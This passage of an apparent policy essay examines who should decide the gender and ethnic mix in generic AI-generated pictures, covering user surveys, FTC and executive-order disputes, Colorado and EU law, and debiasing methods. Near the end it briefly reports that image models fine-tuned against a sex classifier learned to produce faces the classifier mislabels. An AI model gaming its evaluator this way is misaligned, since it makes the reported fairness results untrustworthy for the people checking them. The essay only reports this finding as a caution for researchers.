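The researchers treat the 26% as a lower bound because participants had answered 15 factual questions and may have forgotten their estimates. Of the answers that had the same majority as the participant's estimate but didn't match it exactly, two thirds were off by only one person in ten. The researchers' argument is fair, but asking people for the real share beforehand may also have encouraged some of them to treat it as the right answer.

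Chief executives are the exception. Participants believed that 20% were women but on average wanted about 34% in the pictures, which is a weight of 14/30, or about 0.47, in the blend formula. An average like this could come from people who want opposite things, but 43% of participants chose a mix between their own estimate and an even split. Some of them may have been trying to repeat their estimate and missed by one. This is still the best evidence that a blend appeals to anyone, but it comes from only one of the six categories. For nurses and terrorists, the average also moved significantly towards parity.

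The result for chief executives also shows why a developer can't simply replace "what users believe" with "what is true". Women hold 33% of chief executive jobs in US labour statistics, almost exactly the share participants wanted when they thought they were departing from reality. In the Fortune 500, however, only 11% of chief executives are women. Pictures that matched the labour statistics would please these participants, but using the Fortune 500 figure would show even fewer women than participants believed there were.

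Kay and colleagues' result suggests that a developer is unlikely to correct such beliefs about familiar jobs by choosing the right weight. People's estimates of the share of women in a job rose by 0.07 percentage points for each point added to the share of women pictured. At that rate, raising the average estimate from 20% to 33% would take an increase of 186 points, but the share can rise by at most 100. Long exposure might have a larger effect than one page of results, but that is still a guess.

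The survey covered only gender. People who want a realistic number of male thieves may feel differently about a realistic number from each ethnic group, especially for categories that people hold in contempt. The results also don't establish whether users' preferences should determine the choice of distribution.

### Can an accurate picture do wrong?

In 1995 the historian John Hope Franklin gave a party at his Washington club the night before he received the Presidential Medal of Freedom. A woman handed him her coat check and told him to fetch her coat. Franklin was Black, and so were most of the club's attendants, but very few of its members. The philosopher Tamar Szabó Gendler uses this story to describe a dilemma. People who know how a society has sorted people tend to apply that knowledge automatically, even to someone it doesn't fit. To avoid this, they would have to ignore real information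 or keep correcting themselves, and both have drawbacks.

The philosopher Rima Basu argues that a belief can itself wrong someone. Suppose a waiter has good evidence that Black diners tip less on average and concludes that a particular Black customer will tip badly. Basu thinks the customer can reasonably object to the belief, even if the waiter serves everyone equally well and the prediction comes true. Critics reply that a belief can't wrong anyone if it follows the evidence, and that only the way someone is treated can.

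Basu's argument applies to viewers who later meet a real woman on a building site and assume that she is somebody's assistant. It doesn't apply directly to a generic picture, because the engineer in it is invented. Gendler's dilemma fits pictures better, since viewers who see a batch that matches the labour statistics learn the association that leads to such mistakes. But pictures that showed groups in equal numbers might not have helped Franklin, because the woman at the club could see who carried the coats there. Kay and colleagues' results suggest that pictures do little to change what people have learned from experience.

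For some prompts, a model's output can't be defended as accurate. When AlDahoul and colleagues asked Stable Diffusion XL for 10,000 pictures of a terrorist, none showed a white person, and Middle Eastern faces were the most common. No census of terrorists supports that distribution, and it repeats an insulting stereotype of Middle Eastern people. We can object to these pictures without settling whether accurate pictures can wrong people.

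Critics of idealised pictures argue that viewers have an interest in the truth. If a college brochure shows Black students at twice their share of enrolment, an applicant who chooses the college for that reason has a real complaint. So could a student who takes up engineering after seeing pictures with equal numbers of men and women, then finds that five in six colleagues are men. Idealised pictures may also make inequality seem solved and weaken support for reducing it. This is plausible, but none of the experiments above measured it.

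Both sides' arguments in this dispute depend on pictures influencing beliefs. If raising the share of women in pictures by 34 points moves beliefs by only 2.4 points, realistic pictures of engineers do little to entrench the imbalance, and pictures with equal numbers of men and women do little to mislead. Where pictures have a large effect, as with perukers, both worries become serious.

The peruker experiment also shows that accuracy and fair treatment, which usually go together, can conflict. If 90% of perukers really are men, the 90% male page gave participants an accurate impression of the trade, but they then favoured male applicants because of their sex. The equal page gave participants a false impression but made them more willing to hire women. Employers should judge applicants on merit whatever the occupation's gender mix, so the less accurate page did more for fair treatment, although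 it pushed some choices too far in women's favour.

A developer who cares most about what viewers believe therefore has reason to keep *w* near 0, and one who cares most about how viewers treat people has some reason to raise it. The drawback of raising *w* is smaller if the same model gives the real figure to anyone who asks, because a user who needs the truth about engineers can then get it in one sentence, although this doesn't help viewers who never think to ask.

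## Who should set the distribution

Developers currently decide who appears in a generic picture, either by choosing a target distribution or by leaving the model's default alone. They can do this because they train the models, not because anyone appointed them. The US federal government now wants to influence these decisions.

In July 2025 President Trump signed Executive Order 14319, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, which sets two principles for the language models that federal agencies buy: truth-seeking and ideological neutrality. The order criticizes a model, evidently Gemini, that changed the race or sex of the pope, the Founding Fathers and Vikings in pictures. In December 2025 the White House budget office told agencies to write both principles into their contracts.

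Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future and EFF (2026), three American digital rights groups, point out that the order also lists ideas the administration objects to, including unconscious bias and systemic racism. They still think the order may well be lawful, because a government can generally choose what it buys. The order also lets vendors comply by disclosing the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before a user's request.

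Federal purchasing could still affect ordinary users. A developer that meets the conditions by editing a system prompt can easily give agencies one version and everyone else another. But if it has to retrain the model, keeping two versions costs more, and private users may get the one built for the government.

### From advertising to deception

Executive Order 14365, which Trump signed on 11 December 2025, applies beyond government contracts. It directed the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US agency for consumer protection and competition, to explain when the federal ban on deceptive business practices overrides state laws that make developers alter "truthful outputs". The Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law (2026) notes that the order left the FTC no discretion to decide whether the ban overrides such laws, only to explain when it does.

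The result was the FTC's *Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy in Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), which the agency proposed on 1 July after a 2–0 vote. The public had until 31 July to comment. At the end of August, the Federal Register, the US government's official journal, still listed it as a proposal.

The argument, which Inside Privacy's *FTC Seeks Comment on Proposed Policy Statement Addressing AI Accuracy* (2026) summarises, has four steps:

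1. AI companies tell consumers, in their advertising and by selling AI as a tool for solving problems, that their systems aim to give accurate and useful answers.
2. Consumers therefore reasonably expect a system to pursue the objectives they give it.
3. A company that deliberately steers outputs towards a different objective, without telling consumers, misleads them.
4. If this is likely to affect what a reasonable consumer does, the company has broken Section 5 of the FTC Act, which bans deceptive practices.

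Spencer Fane's *FTC Proposes New Policy on AI Accuracy* lists some of the FTC's examples of steering, including adjusting factual answers to fit an ideology, building in "equity" goals, and avoiding politically sensitive topics without telling users. A company can protect itself by disclosing the steering, but not in the small print. According to a passage reproduced in Compliance Alliance's *Proposed Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy in Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), the company must make clear that it puts other objectives ahead of the ones consumers requested or would expect.

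The theory works well for statistics. Suppose a company advertises accurate answers, then trains its model to say that half of US engineers are women because the company thinks users should believe it. A user who relies on that figure has a fair complaint because it is false, even if the company meant well.

Advertising is much weaker evidence of what users expect from generic pictures. A user who asks for "an engineer" may expect a typical engineer, a realistic cross-section or just a usable illustration. In the survey by Richter and colleagues, only 26% of answers about the most appropriate mix matched the participant's own estimate of the real mix. The survey asked what people wanted, not what they expected a product to deliver, so it doesn't refute the FTC. But the FTC would need evidence of its own, and the three digital rights groups note that the agency cites no survey or complaint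 data on what consumers expect.

The groups are less convincing about the advertising. They argue that the promises the FTC quotes, xAI's "truth-seeking AI companion" and Anthropic's "safe, accurate, and secure" model, are different commitments. They are, but both mention truth or accuracy, which is what the first step requires. The Lawyers' Committee replies that surveys show widespread distrust of AI, but people can doubt that a product works well without suspecting that its maker has given it a hidden aim.

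### Steering and drifting

The FTC treats deliberate steering differently from hallucinations, the false statements models produce because of technical limitations. Arnold & Porter's *FTC's Proposed Policy Statement on AI Accuracy and Preemption* (2026) explains that hallucinations don't by themselves raise a Section 5 concern, but misleading consumers about how often they happen may.

The FTC's reasoning makes sense for false statements but gives odd results for a mix of people. The table applies it to pictures of US engineers, 16% of whom are women. The last column is an inference from that reasoning, not a ruling, and it assumes the developer advertises accuracy.

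| What the developer does | Women in the pictures | Error against labour statistics | Deception? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaves the default alone | 3% | 13 points too few | Probably not |
| Tunes the model to match labour statistics | 16% | None | No |
| Tunes the model to an even split without saying so | 50% | 34 points too many | Possibly |
| Tunes the model to an even split and says so prominently | 50% | 34 points too many | Probably not |

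A developer can therefore be off by 13 points through neglect and face little risk. The training of OLMo 3 is harder to classify because it greatly raised the odds of a female character, apparently without anyone intending it. A rule against steering wouldn't cover that shift, however far it moved the model from the labour statistics. The risk grows if a developer measures the error and still advertises realistic pictures, because that would be an ordinary false claim about a product.

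The proposal has supporters. Sayyed (2026), in a comment published by the think tank TechFreedom, endorses its treatment of motive and disclosure. Sayyed thinks that reputational, political or legal reasons for steering outputs do not excuse companies if consumers are misled. The Foundation for Defense of Democracies, in *Regarding the Proposed Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy* (2026), argues more generally that the integrity of AI systems is a consumer protection issue because Americans increasingly get their information through them.

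Sayyed is right that motive shouldn't matter, but that principle is hard to reconcile with the FTC's focus on ideology. The digital rights groups quote the FTC's warnings about "historical injustices" and "so-called 'equity'", both of which concern one side of a political argument. If motive is irrelevant, a developer that quietly removes women from its pictures of engineers to avoid being called woke is in the same position as one that quietly adds them.

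### The claim against Colorado

The FTC's main example of a troublesome state law is Colorado's 2024 act against discrimination by AI systems. Executive Order 14365 claimed that the act made companies "embed ideological bias". Tech Policy Press' *The FTC Statement on AI Bias Lacks Conviction* points out that the act didn't expressly require this, though it did require measures against discrimination.

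Colorado has since replaced that act with a narrower one, SB 26-189, which the governor signed on 14 May 2026. Davis Polk's *Colorado repeals and replaces landmark AI Act* (2026) reports that the new law drops the duty of reasonable care, the compulsory risk-management programmes and the impact assessments. It focuses on what happens after an automated system contributes to an important decision against someone. According to the Colorado General Assembly's *Automated Decision-Making Technology*, the organisation using the system must describe the system's role in plain language within 30 days. The person can correct wrong data and ask for a human to reconsider the decision.

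The law takes effect on 1 January 2027 if Colorado's attorney general finishes the necessary rules by then. A draft of the rules appeared in August. xAI has sued over the law, and Chambers' *Artificial Intelligence 2026* (2026) reports that the company has 28 days after the rulemaking to ask the court to block it, and that the court has put enforcement on hold until it rules on that request.

The FTC objects to a section of a Colorado law that can make AI companies liable for discriminatory results when customers use their systems. It fears that companies will alter accurate outputs to avoid this liability. The FTC (2026) describes the law as "impliedly preempted" where it conflicts with federal rules, meaning that federal law overrides it even though Congress never said that it would.

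The FTC's allowance for disclosure undermines this claim. Suppose a company adjusts a loan-scoring model to comply with Colorado law and tells every lender so on the first page of the contract. By the FTC's reasoning, the lenders are no longer deceived, so the state law doesn't force the company to deceive anyone. The FTC could still argue that the law obstructs the purposes of the FTC Act, but it would have to explain how, since that act is supposed to prevent deception.

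EPIC (2026), a privacy organisation, also argues that the FTC has no authority to override state laws. The digital rights groups add that a policy statement doesn't have the force of law, even when final. The agency uses it to explain how it reads the statute, and a court would decide for itself whether that reading is right. A company that can't afford a long case may follow the FTC's reading anyway, so the statement could influence companies even if no court upholds it.

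The dispute over Colorado is mostly irrelevant to generic pictures. SB 26-189 concerns decisions about people, such as who gets a loan, so the state can enforce it in full without affecting how many of the engineers an image model draws are women.

### Does correcting bias make a model less accurate?

The title of the FTC's proposal implies that companies which correct for bias give up accuracy. The Lawyers' Committee disputes this, citing a 2023 Bloomberg investigation of an image generator that under-represented some groups compared with the actual workforce. Correcting such a bias makes the images more accurate. The National Consumer Law Center, which represents low-income consumers, also rejects the idea that addressing bias makes a system less accurate in *Proposed Policy Would Create Confusion and Reduce Compliance with Antidiscrimination Laws*.

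Correcting a model's default can make its outputs more accurate, but correcting too far makes them less accurate. If 3% of the engineers a model draws are women and the share in labour statistics is 16%, raising the model's share to 16% removes the error. Raising it further creates an error in the other direction, though the pictures remain closer to the statistics than the original ones until the share reaches 29%, which is 13 points too high. An even split is further from the statistics than the default was. The civil rights groups are therefore right about a developer that moves from 3% to 16%, but the FTC has a point about one that moves to 50% and still calls its pictures accurate.

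Decisions about people raise a different problem. The ACLU (2026), a civil liberties organisation, describes a LinkedIn system that recommended more men than women for jobs because men looked for work more aggressively, a difference unrelated to qualifications. Here too a correction would improve accuracy, since the system was supposed to find suitable candidates. The Lawyers' Committee describes a tenant-screening system that accepts white applicants and rejects similar Black ones. If the applicants really are similar, treating them alike would not make the screening less accurate.

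But anti-discrimination law can't depend entirely on such cases. A unisex premium can predict a customer's claims less well than one based on sex, and European law requires it anyway. A legislature that bans the use of sex may be giving up some accuracy on purpose, and it should admit this rather than promise that fairness will always improve predictions. An insurer that charges men and women the same is setting a price, not claiming that they have the same number of accidents, so the loss of accuracy doesn't show that the law makes anyone lie.

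### Speech and decisions

The ACLU bases its objection on that difference. It treats a developer's rules about what a model may say as editorial decisions protected by the First Amendment to the US Constitution, like a social media company's rules about posts. Choosing whom to hire, house or lend to is conduct, and states can regulate it even when a company makes the choice with software. The ACLU cites a federal court's decision to let a discrimination claim proceed against Workday, whose software had screened a man for more than a hundred jobs he didn't get.

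If the ACLU is right, the US government can't easily impose any target on generic pictures. A law requiring half of all pictured engineers to be women would be as legally doubtful as one requiring 16%. But the law is not settled. The ACLU's argument centres on *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), a Supreme Court decision about social media platforms. The AI rulings the ACLU cites protected political speech that people had made with AI, which is not quite the same as protecting the rules of the company that built the model.

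Some pictures are on the border between speech and conduct. Suppose an employer uses an image model to illustrate a recruitment campaign, and every picture shows a man. Each picture is expression, but the campaign is part of how the employer hires. In *Pittsburgh Press* (1973), another case the ACLU cites, the Supreme Court let a city stop a newspaper from sorting job advertisements into columns for men and women. That decision suggests that expression loses some of its protection when an employer uses it to discriminate. The decision doesn't make the image model's default illegal, and the employer is the more obvious party to hold responsible.

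The digital rights groups object mainly to the government acting as an arbiter of truth. They compare this to an agency ordering newspapers either to put accuracy first, as the agency understands it, or to print a prominent notice confessing their ideology. Most people would call that censorship. The groups also warn that a later administration could use the same power against a model's answers on climate science or vaccines, and say they would oppose that too.

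Their technical argument is that developers have no unaltered version of a model to return to. A freshly trained language model has little practical use, and every way of turning it into an assistant involves choosing which answers to prefer. The evidence from OLMo 3 fits this well, because each stage of tuning changed the share of women in its stories. But the groups go too far when they call accuracy an incoherent standard for such models. They concede that individual facts can be right or wrong, and the share of women among engineers is such a fact.

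In *R Street Comment on FTC "Policy Statement Addressing AI Accuracy"* (2026), the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, shares the FTC's concern about state AI laws but disagrees about the remedy. It counts more than 1,800 pending AI bills in the United States, most of them in state legislatures, and worries that the strictest large state will end up setting the rules for everyone. It wants Congress to address this with a national law, rather than have the FTC police what the institute calls "algorithmic speech".

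R Street's worry about large states also applies to the federal government. If companies can't build a separate model for each state, a federal view about the right mix of people in model outputs would affect every American user, and probably many users in other countries who can't vote in U.S. elections.

The commenters agree more than their tone suggests. The ACLU and the digital rights groups both accept that the FTC can act against false claims about what an AI product does. The FTC has already done so over an "AI lawyer", a weapons scanner and a tool for detecting AI-written text. A developer that advertises pictures "matching US labour statistics" but delivers an even split would fit this pattern, and the FTC could act without needing a new theory of ideology or deciding which mix is right.

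### European law and developers' own rules

European law doesn't prescribe a mix of people for generated pictures. The directive that led to unisex insurance prices excludes the content of media and advertising. The directive on race and ethnic origin has no such exclusion, but a claimant would have to show that a picture amounted to worse treatment in access to something the directive covers, such as a service. That is difficult when the harm comes from many pictures together. A thousand pictures of white male engineers may give a poor impression of everyone else without treating any particular person worse.

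The EU's AI Act places its heaviest duties on high-risk systems, such as those that select job applicants. Developers of these systems must check the data for biases that could lead to unlawful discrimination. For generated images, the act mainly requires a mark showing that AI made them. Viewers can learn from the mark that the engineer in a picture may not exist, but not whether the mix of engineers is realistic. So European law, like the ACLU, distinguishes decisions about people from depictions of them, though not for the ACLU's constitutional reasons.

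That leaves a lot to the developers' own rules. The ACLU quotes OpenAI's Model Spec, which describes how the company's models should behave. Under the December 2025 version, models should answer factual questions with "evidence-based information from reliable sources". This is clear guidance for a question about how many engineers are women, but it doesn't settle whether a picture of an engineer should show a woman or a man, because both images are equally consistent with the evidence.

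Google's explanation of the Gemini failure has the same gap. Under a rule such as "be objective" or "show a range", a developer can defend almost any mix after the fact. A specific rule, such as "engineers match national labour statistics, updated every January", is much more useful because people can check whether the developer has broken it.

### Comparing the candidates

Seven kinds of decision-maker could plausibly set a distribution. The table compares them on what they know, whether people have reason to accept their choice, what might distort it, and how quickly they can correct a mistake.

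| Decision-maker | Knowledge | Legitimacy | Conflict of interest | Correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developers | What their models produce | Weak: users can leave but not vote | Sales, contracts and fear of complaints | Days or weeks |
| Users | What the picture is for | Strong for their own pictures | May want to mislead an audience | Immediate |
| Legislatures | Whatever hearings and studies reveal | Strong, but only within their borders | Elections and lobbying | Years |
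| Regulators | Expertise in their own field | Limited to what the statute allows | Pressure from government and industry | Months or years |
| Courts | Evidence from the two sides | Strong on rights, weaker on policy | Usually small | Years, and only if someone sues |
| Statistical offices | Base rates | Strong on counts, none on targets | Small if they are independent | Usually yearly |
| Public panels | Members' values and the evidence they hear | Depends on who takes part | Organisers choose the questions | Months |

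The strongest argument for letting developers set the distribution is that they can respond to mistakes quickly, but this helps only with mistakes that people notice. When Google paused Gemini's generation of images of people, it was responding to a mistake that anyone could see in a single picture of a Black soldier in a 1943 German uniform. Nobody can see from one picture that a model draws too few female engineers, so that error can last for years without embarrassing the developer.

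The case for letting users set the distribution is that only they know why they want the picture. A teacher preparing a lesson on discrimination may want it to show the real share of each group, while a school recruiting girls for an engineering course may want mostly women. Neither needs a government or a developer to decide for them. The case is weaker when the choice could harm other people, as when a college doubles the number of Black students in its brochure. User choice also doesn't settle what the default should be for people who express no preference.

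The FTC's proposal shows why it is risky to let regulators set targets. The agency's chairman presented the policy as part of the president's plan for American dominance in AI, and an executive order determined the main conclusion before the public could comment. Such an agency may still be good at enforcing a clear rule against false advertising, but it is less suited to deciding how many women should appear among engineers, because its answer could change after every presidential election.

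Statistical offices should not prescribe distributions. The Bureau of Labor Statistics can count female engineers credibly because it has no official view on how many there should be. If it also recommended what share of engineers in generated images should be women, people who disliked that target would have a reason to distrust the counts.

A court might never hear a complaint that a model draws too few female engineers. The women in *Manhart* could show a judge how much less pay they took home, but someone with this complaint could show only a batch of pictures, not a comparable loss of their own. If a court did hear the case, it would have to choose between targets without a statute to interpret.

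One form of public deliberation is the citizens' panel, whose organisers select people at random, let them hear evidence and arguments, and ask them to recommend a policy. This improves on a survey because members can learn the facts first. If someone had told Richter and colleagues' participants how much women's share of chief executives differs between the labour statistics and the Fortune 500, they might have chosen a different mix and might have wanted to discuss which figure was relevant.

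A panel still needs a rule for combining its members' views. Suppose 60 of 100 members want the share of women among pictured engineers to match the real 16%, and 40 want an even split. A majority vote gives 16%. Averaging their answers gives 0.6 × 16 + 0.4 × 50 = 29.6%, which no member asked for. A panel in one country also has no obvious authority over users in another. Panels can give good advice, but they are a poor substitute for letting people choose.

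### What the insurance record suggests

European insurance has tested a way to separate setting rules from measuring facts. The legislature decided that men and women should pay the same prices, and insurers kept their statistics on how the risks differ. A similar split would suit models. Whoever decides that a model should depict equal numbers of male and female engineers should not change its answer about how many engineers are women.

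The exemption's condition that somebody publish the supporting data is also worth copying, but with a penalty for failing to meet it. Belgium let its insurers charge different premiums before the figures were published, so customers couldn't check the justification. A developer that claims to "match reality" should have to name its source or lose the right to make the claim.

A developer that adopts an above-parity target as a temporary measure should set a date on which the target lapses unless someone makes the case for it again. A promise to review the target is weaker. The European exemption included such a promise, and the court still objected that the exemption had no time limit.

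The legal process has been slow in these cases, however. The challenge to Belgium's law took at least four years to end the exemption, and five years after Montana's legislature voted to repeal the state's ban, a court there was still dealing with the repeal. Image models can change several times in a year, so a statute that named a percentage, or even a method of tuning, would probably be out of date before a court first ruled on it.

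Insurers also sell policies separately in each jurisdiction, so Europe and Montana can have different rules without much trouble. Image models usually serve many countries at once. A developer could vary the default by the user's location, but then a Finnish company making pictures for American customers would get the Finnish mix. National rules suit image models less well because it is often unclear which country a picture belongs to.

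Outsiders can check an image model's outputs more easily than they could check insurers' pricing. The British government's review of the unisex rule relied largely on what the industry told it, whereas anyone with access to an image model can generate 1,000 pictures of engineers and count how many show members of each group. This makes a published target much easier to enforce than a pricing rule, even if the only penalty is embarrassment.

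### Dividing the job

No single candidate in the table should set every distribution, because the five kinds of request need different things. The allocation below gives each decision to someone with the relevant knowledge and a reasonable claim to make it.

| Kind of request | Who decides | Who checks |
|---|---|---|
| Specific or historical fact | Nobody: the record settles it | Users and outside testers |
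| Question about a statistic | Statistical offices supply the figure, and the developer states which population it describes | Regulators, if a company makes false claims about accuracy |
| Generic example | The user, or the developer's published default if the user has no preference | Outside auditors, with advice from public panels |
| Simulated population | The user names the population, and statistical offices supply its make-up | The user |
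| Judgement or decision about an individual | Legislatures set the rules | Regulators and courts |

Legislatures should set the distribution for decisions about individuals, because these decisions can deprive someone of a job or a home and the people affected often didn't choose the system. Rental applicants, unlike chatbot users, can't avoid a landlord's screening software by switching to another product. Neither a company's view of fairness nor a customer's preference can substitute for law here. Colorado's right to an explanation and a human review is an example of such a law.

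For generic examples, the allocation lets governments require a developer to publish its default, but not choose what that default is. The digital rights groups think US courts may accept some compulsory disclosures if they are purely factual, and they contrast these with a confession that the company has put ideology before accuracy. "In our tests, 48% of pictured engineers were women" is a factual disclosure, but a developer that prescribes an even split for honest reasons could reasonably refuse to sign "We sacrifice accuracy for equity," which is an opinion about the company.

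A serious weakness of this arrangement is that it lets a few companies set the default, which is what most people will see if they never state a preference. Those companies have no public mandate, yet their choices may shape what millions of people picture when they think of an engineer. A user who gets four images can't tell that anyone chose the distribution. Switching to a competitor helps little if the main competitors have trained on similar data and fear the same complaints. Someone who wouldn't let an insurer decide whether women should pay more may well object to an AI company deciding how often women appear.

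The case for legislating a default is weaker for pictures than for insurance, partly because less is at stake. An insurer's decision takes money from a particular customer, whereas Kay and colleagues' experiment suggests that pictures do little to change beliefs about familiar jobs, at least in the short term. The case for pictures would become much stronger if long-term studies found large effects, or if one company came to supply most of the pictures people see.

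The alternatives to letting companies set the default are also worse at present. A government that sets the default for pictures has to decide which ideas about men, women and ethnic groups to promote, and the American orders show how quickly that becomes a fight over a list of forbidden concepts. If a company sets a bad default, rivals can at least offer a different one, and users can ask for something else.

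Developers could also voluntarily give up some of this power. A developer could ask a randomly selected panel in each of its larger markets to choose the default for generic pictures, and promise in advance to follow the result for two years. The developer would still write the question and could break its promise, but it would have to do so in public.

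## Producing, testing and disclosing the chosen distribution

Suppose a developer has chosen a target of 40% women for the hypothetical occupation in which women make up 30% of workers. Getting a model to produce that share is a separate problem, because a model that can state a percentage correctly often can't generate outputs in that proportion.

### Why knowing the rate is not enough

If 70% of the workers in an occupation are men, a model that always gives its most likely answer will show a man every time, however accurately it has learned the real share. Researchers call this mode collapse.

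In *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, Jang, Kim and Lee (2026) told GPT-4o to choose option A 70% of the time and option B 30% of the time. It chose A in all 200 calls. When they swapped the percentages, it chose B instead. But when they asked for the whole distribution in one call, it gave 70% and 30%.

Tuning seems to make the collapse worse. In OLMo 2, an open model, the average distance from the requested distribution rose at every stage, from 0.24 before tuning to 0.44 after the final stage, on a scale from 0 to 1. Rewording the request helped little. Jang and colleagues tried eight ways of asking GPT-4o for one answer at a time, and the average distance never fell below 0.43. One prompt told the model to follow a sampling procedure, but this requires a random number, and the model's numbers aren't random. When asked for a whole number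 from 1 to 100, it picked 42 in 78% of calls.

Asking for a list of examples in one call reduced the distance to 0.03. A developer can therefore request ten characters at once, or make the random choice with ordinary software and give the model the result.

A developer who checks outputs one at a time will miss mode collapse because each output may be excellent (*Evaluation Blindness*, 2026).

### Changing the training data or the prompt

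A developer can rebalance the training data. If women are 25% of the people in the training pictures for an occupation, using each picture of a woman twice gives 50 women for every 75 men, or 40% women. This doesn't guarantee that the model will generate the same mix, since later tuning can shift it. The developer also has to rebalance the pictures whose captions leave out the worker's sex, because those captions most resemble users' prompts.

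Rebalancing can't add people who are missing from the data altogether, a limit that *CompDiff enables fair and zero shot medical image generation across demographic intersections* (2026) describes for medical images. It also takes a lot of resources, and *Training-Free Debiasing of Diffusion Models via CLIP-Guided Denoising Optimization* (2026) notes that such methods are hard to apply to closed models or models already in use.

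Rewriting prompts takes far fewer resources. *Prompting Away Stereotypes?* (Raza, Powers and colleagues, 2025) compared plain prompts with prompts that asked for diversity, using five image models and ten pictures per combination. With the diversity prompts, Grok-2's images of chief executives went from no women to all women. Imagen 4's images of nurses went from 100% women to 40%, while DALL·E 3's barely changed, from 30% to 29%. The share of women in FLUX.1's images of chief executives fell from 56% to 33%. Ten pictures are too few to draw conclusions from the smaller changes, but Grok-2's change was not due to chance.

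A word like "diverse" doesn't specify a proportion. Software can set one by adding "female" to a random 40% of prompts for an occupation and "male" to the rest. This works if the image model follows instructions and the software leaves unchanged any prompt that already determines who should appear, which Gemini failed to do.

### Steering and fine-tuning

Diffusion models, the most common image generators in this research, start from random noise and remove it step by step until a picture appears. Steering methods intervene during those steps. *Fair Diffusion* (Friedrich, Brack and colleagues, 2023) describes an early example. The software checks the prompt for a listed occupation and makes a random draw with probabilities set by the user, such as 50/50 or 70/30. Depending on the result, it pushes each step towards "female person" and away from "male person", or the reverse.

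In one test, the target was an even split between women and men in generated images of 150 occupations. The median share of women came within 4 percentage points of 50%, both for occupations where the original model leaned male and for those where it leaned female. But "a photo of the face of a dishwasher" was hard to steer because the model often drew the appliance, and instructions to show non-binary people gave unreliable results. The method does not correct occupations missing from its list.

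Later steering methods have made it easier to set a target distribution, but the process is still not automatic. *Fully Unsupervised Self-debiasing of Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2025) demonstrates steering to a 70:30 split of men and women. In *FairImagen*, the mix of firefighters began to change only once the steering strength was somewhat above zero, so developers have to calibrate the strength and can't assume that the middle setting gives an even split. *FairGen* (2025) offers a method for holding outputs to any target, but explicitly leaves open which target is fair.

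Fine-tuning changes the model itself, so it needs no list of occupations once training is over. The best-known version is from Shen, Du and colleagues (2023), in *Finetuning Text-to-Image Diffusion Models for Fairness*:

1. The model draws a batch of pictures for one prompt, and a classifier estimates how likely each face is to be a woman's.
2. The method works out the smallest set of changes that would make the batch match the target.
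3. Each picture gets a label, "man" or "woman", according to that plan, and training pushes the model towards pictures that the classifier would label that way.
4. Further penalties keep the rest of the picture close to the original and the face realistic.

If a batch of ten shows one woman and the target is 40% women, the method relabels about three of the men as women, starting with those whose classification is most ambiguous. It averages over many random batches that fit the target and skips doubtful cases, so it doesn't require exactly four women in every batch.

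With an even split as the target, the average gap between the sexes in 50 test occupations fell from 67 percentage points to 23, equivalent to going from an 84:16 split to about 62:38. Some of the remaining gap is noise, since a model equally likely to produce either sex would still show an average gap of about 10 points in batches of 60.

Shen and colleagues also set an uneven target, with 25% of the people aged about 40 or over. The average share rose only from 20.2% in the original model to 24.8%. The main improvement was in consistency between occupations, with the standard deviation falling from 26 points to 9. The original model had, for example, drawn only older senators.

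A model trained against a classifier can also learn to produce images that the classifier mislabels. When Shen and colleagues fine-tuned the part of the model that generates the image, the classifier labeled some faces as one sex when they looked like the other to people. The researchers recommend fine-tuning the part that interprets the prompt instead.

A user can undo some of this work by changing a setting. Many image tools have a guidance scale, which controls how strongly the prompt shapes the picture. *Stay Fair! Ensuring Group Fairness in Diffusion Models Across Guidance Scales* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2026) found that raising the scale tends to favour the majority group. In a model fine-tuned by Shen and colleagues' method at one guidance scale, the share of women varied by an average of 19.3 points across five scales. A correction to the guidance step cut this to 9.4 points. *How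 I Met Your Bias* (2025) reports that the number of noise-removal steps matters too, so developers should test every setting they offer.

For language models, Arabi, Smith and Yadav (2026), in *Sample What You Say*, give each output its own score, equal to

2 × (the target share of its group − that group's share of the other outputs in the batch).

For example, a batch of ten stories might have one about a woman and nine about men, with a target of 40% about women. The story about a woman scores 2 × (0.4 − 0) = 0.8, because none of the other nine is about a woman. Each story about a man scores 2 × (0.6 − 0.89) ≈ −0.58, because eight of the other nine are about men. Training then makes stories about women more likely. If every story got the same score for the whole batch, the model would learn nothing, because this kind of training compares each output's score with the batch average, and every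 difference would be zero.

When told to simulate a coin that lands heads 0.5% of the time, a small model gave heads a probability of 67.8% before training and 4.1% afterwards. This is a large improvement, but 4.1% is still about eight times the target. The method has not yet been shown to work for the sex of characters in stories, where the prompt states no percentage.

### Where the 40% has to hold

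"40% women" can describe one picture of ten people, the pictures one user receives, or all the pictures the model draws for all users. The table compares three ways software can decide who appears, all of which give 40% women across all users.

| The software makes a random draw for | Pictures of ten people that show no women | Users who see only men in four single portraits |
|---|---|---|
| Each person | 0.6% | 13% |
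| Each picture | 60% | 13% |
| Each user | 60% | 60% |

The developer can be stricter and put exactly four women in every group of ten, or two in every five portraits that a user requests. The rule for portraits requires the software to remember earlier requests.

Current models behave very differently at these levels. In *Generative AI May Reinforce Social Biases in Software Engineering Education*, Entezami, Lan and Endres (2026) took 25 prompts from university course materials and generated ten pictures per prompt with GPT Image 2 and Imagen 4. All 64 of GPT Image 2's pictures of a person programming alone showed a man. Women were 9 of the 134 people (7%) across all its single-person pictures, but 212 of the 460 people (46%) in its group pictures.

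Women make up 37% of the people when those counts are pooled, close to a 40% target, but someone who asks for one programmer will almost never get a woman. The pooled figure would mislead an auditor whatever causes the difference between the two kinds of picture. The number of people in a picture may not explain all of it, because the two kinds came from different prompts.

OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-4o System Card* (2025) reports a similar pattern. Women were 21% of the people in pictures of individuals and 44% in pictures of groups. OpenAI also generated 20 pictures for each prompt, and only 46% of the prompts for individuals produced both sexes. If every prompt had a 21% chance of producing a woman, all 20 pictures would show men less than 1% of the time. The average must therefore include many prompts that nearly always produce the same sex.

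### Labels guessed from appearance

Every count above depends on a person or program guessing someone's sex from a picture, so the labels describe apparent sex. Entezami and colleagues used two human annotators and a separate label for people whose sex was unclear. In Imagen 4's group pictures of managers, they counted 60 men, 29 women and 20 unclear cases. Women are 27% of everyone counted but 33% of the people with a clear label, so a developer should decide beforehand how to treat unclear cases.

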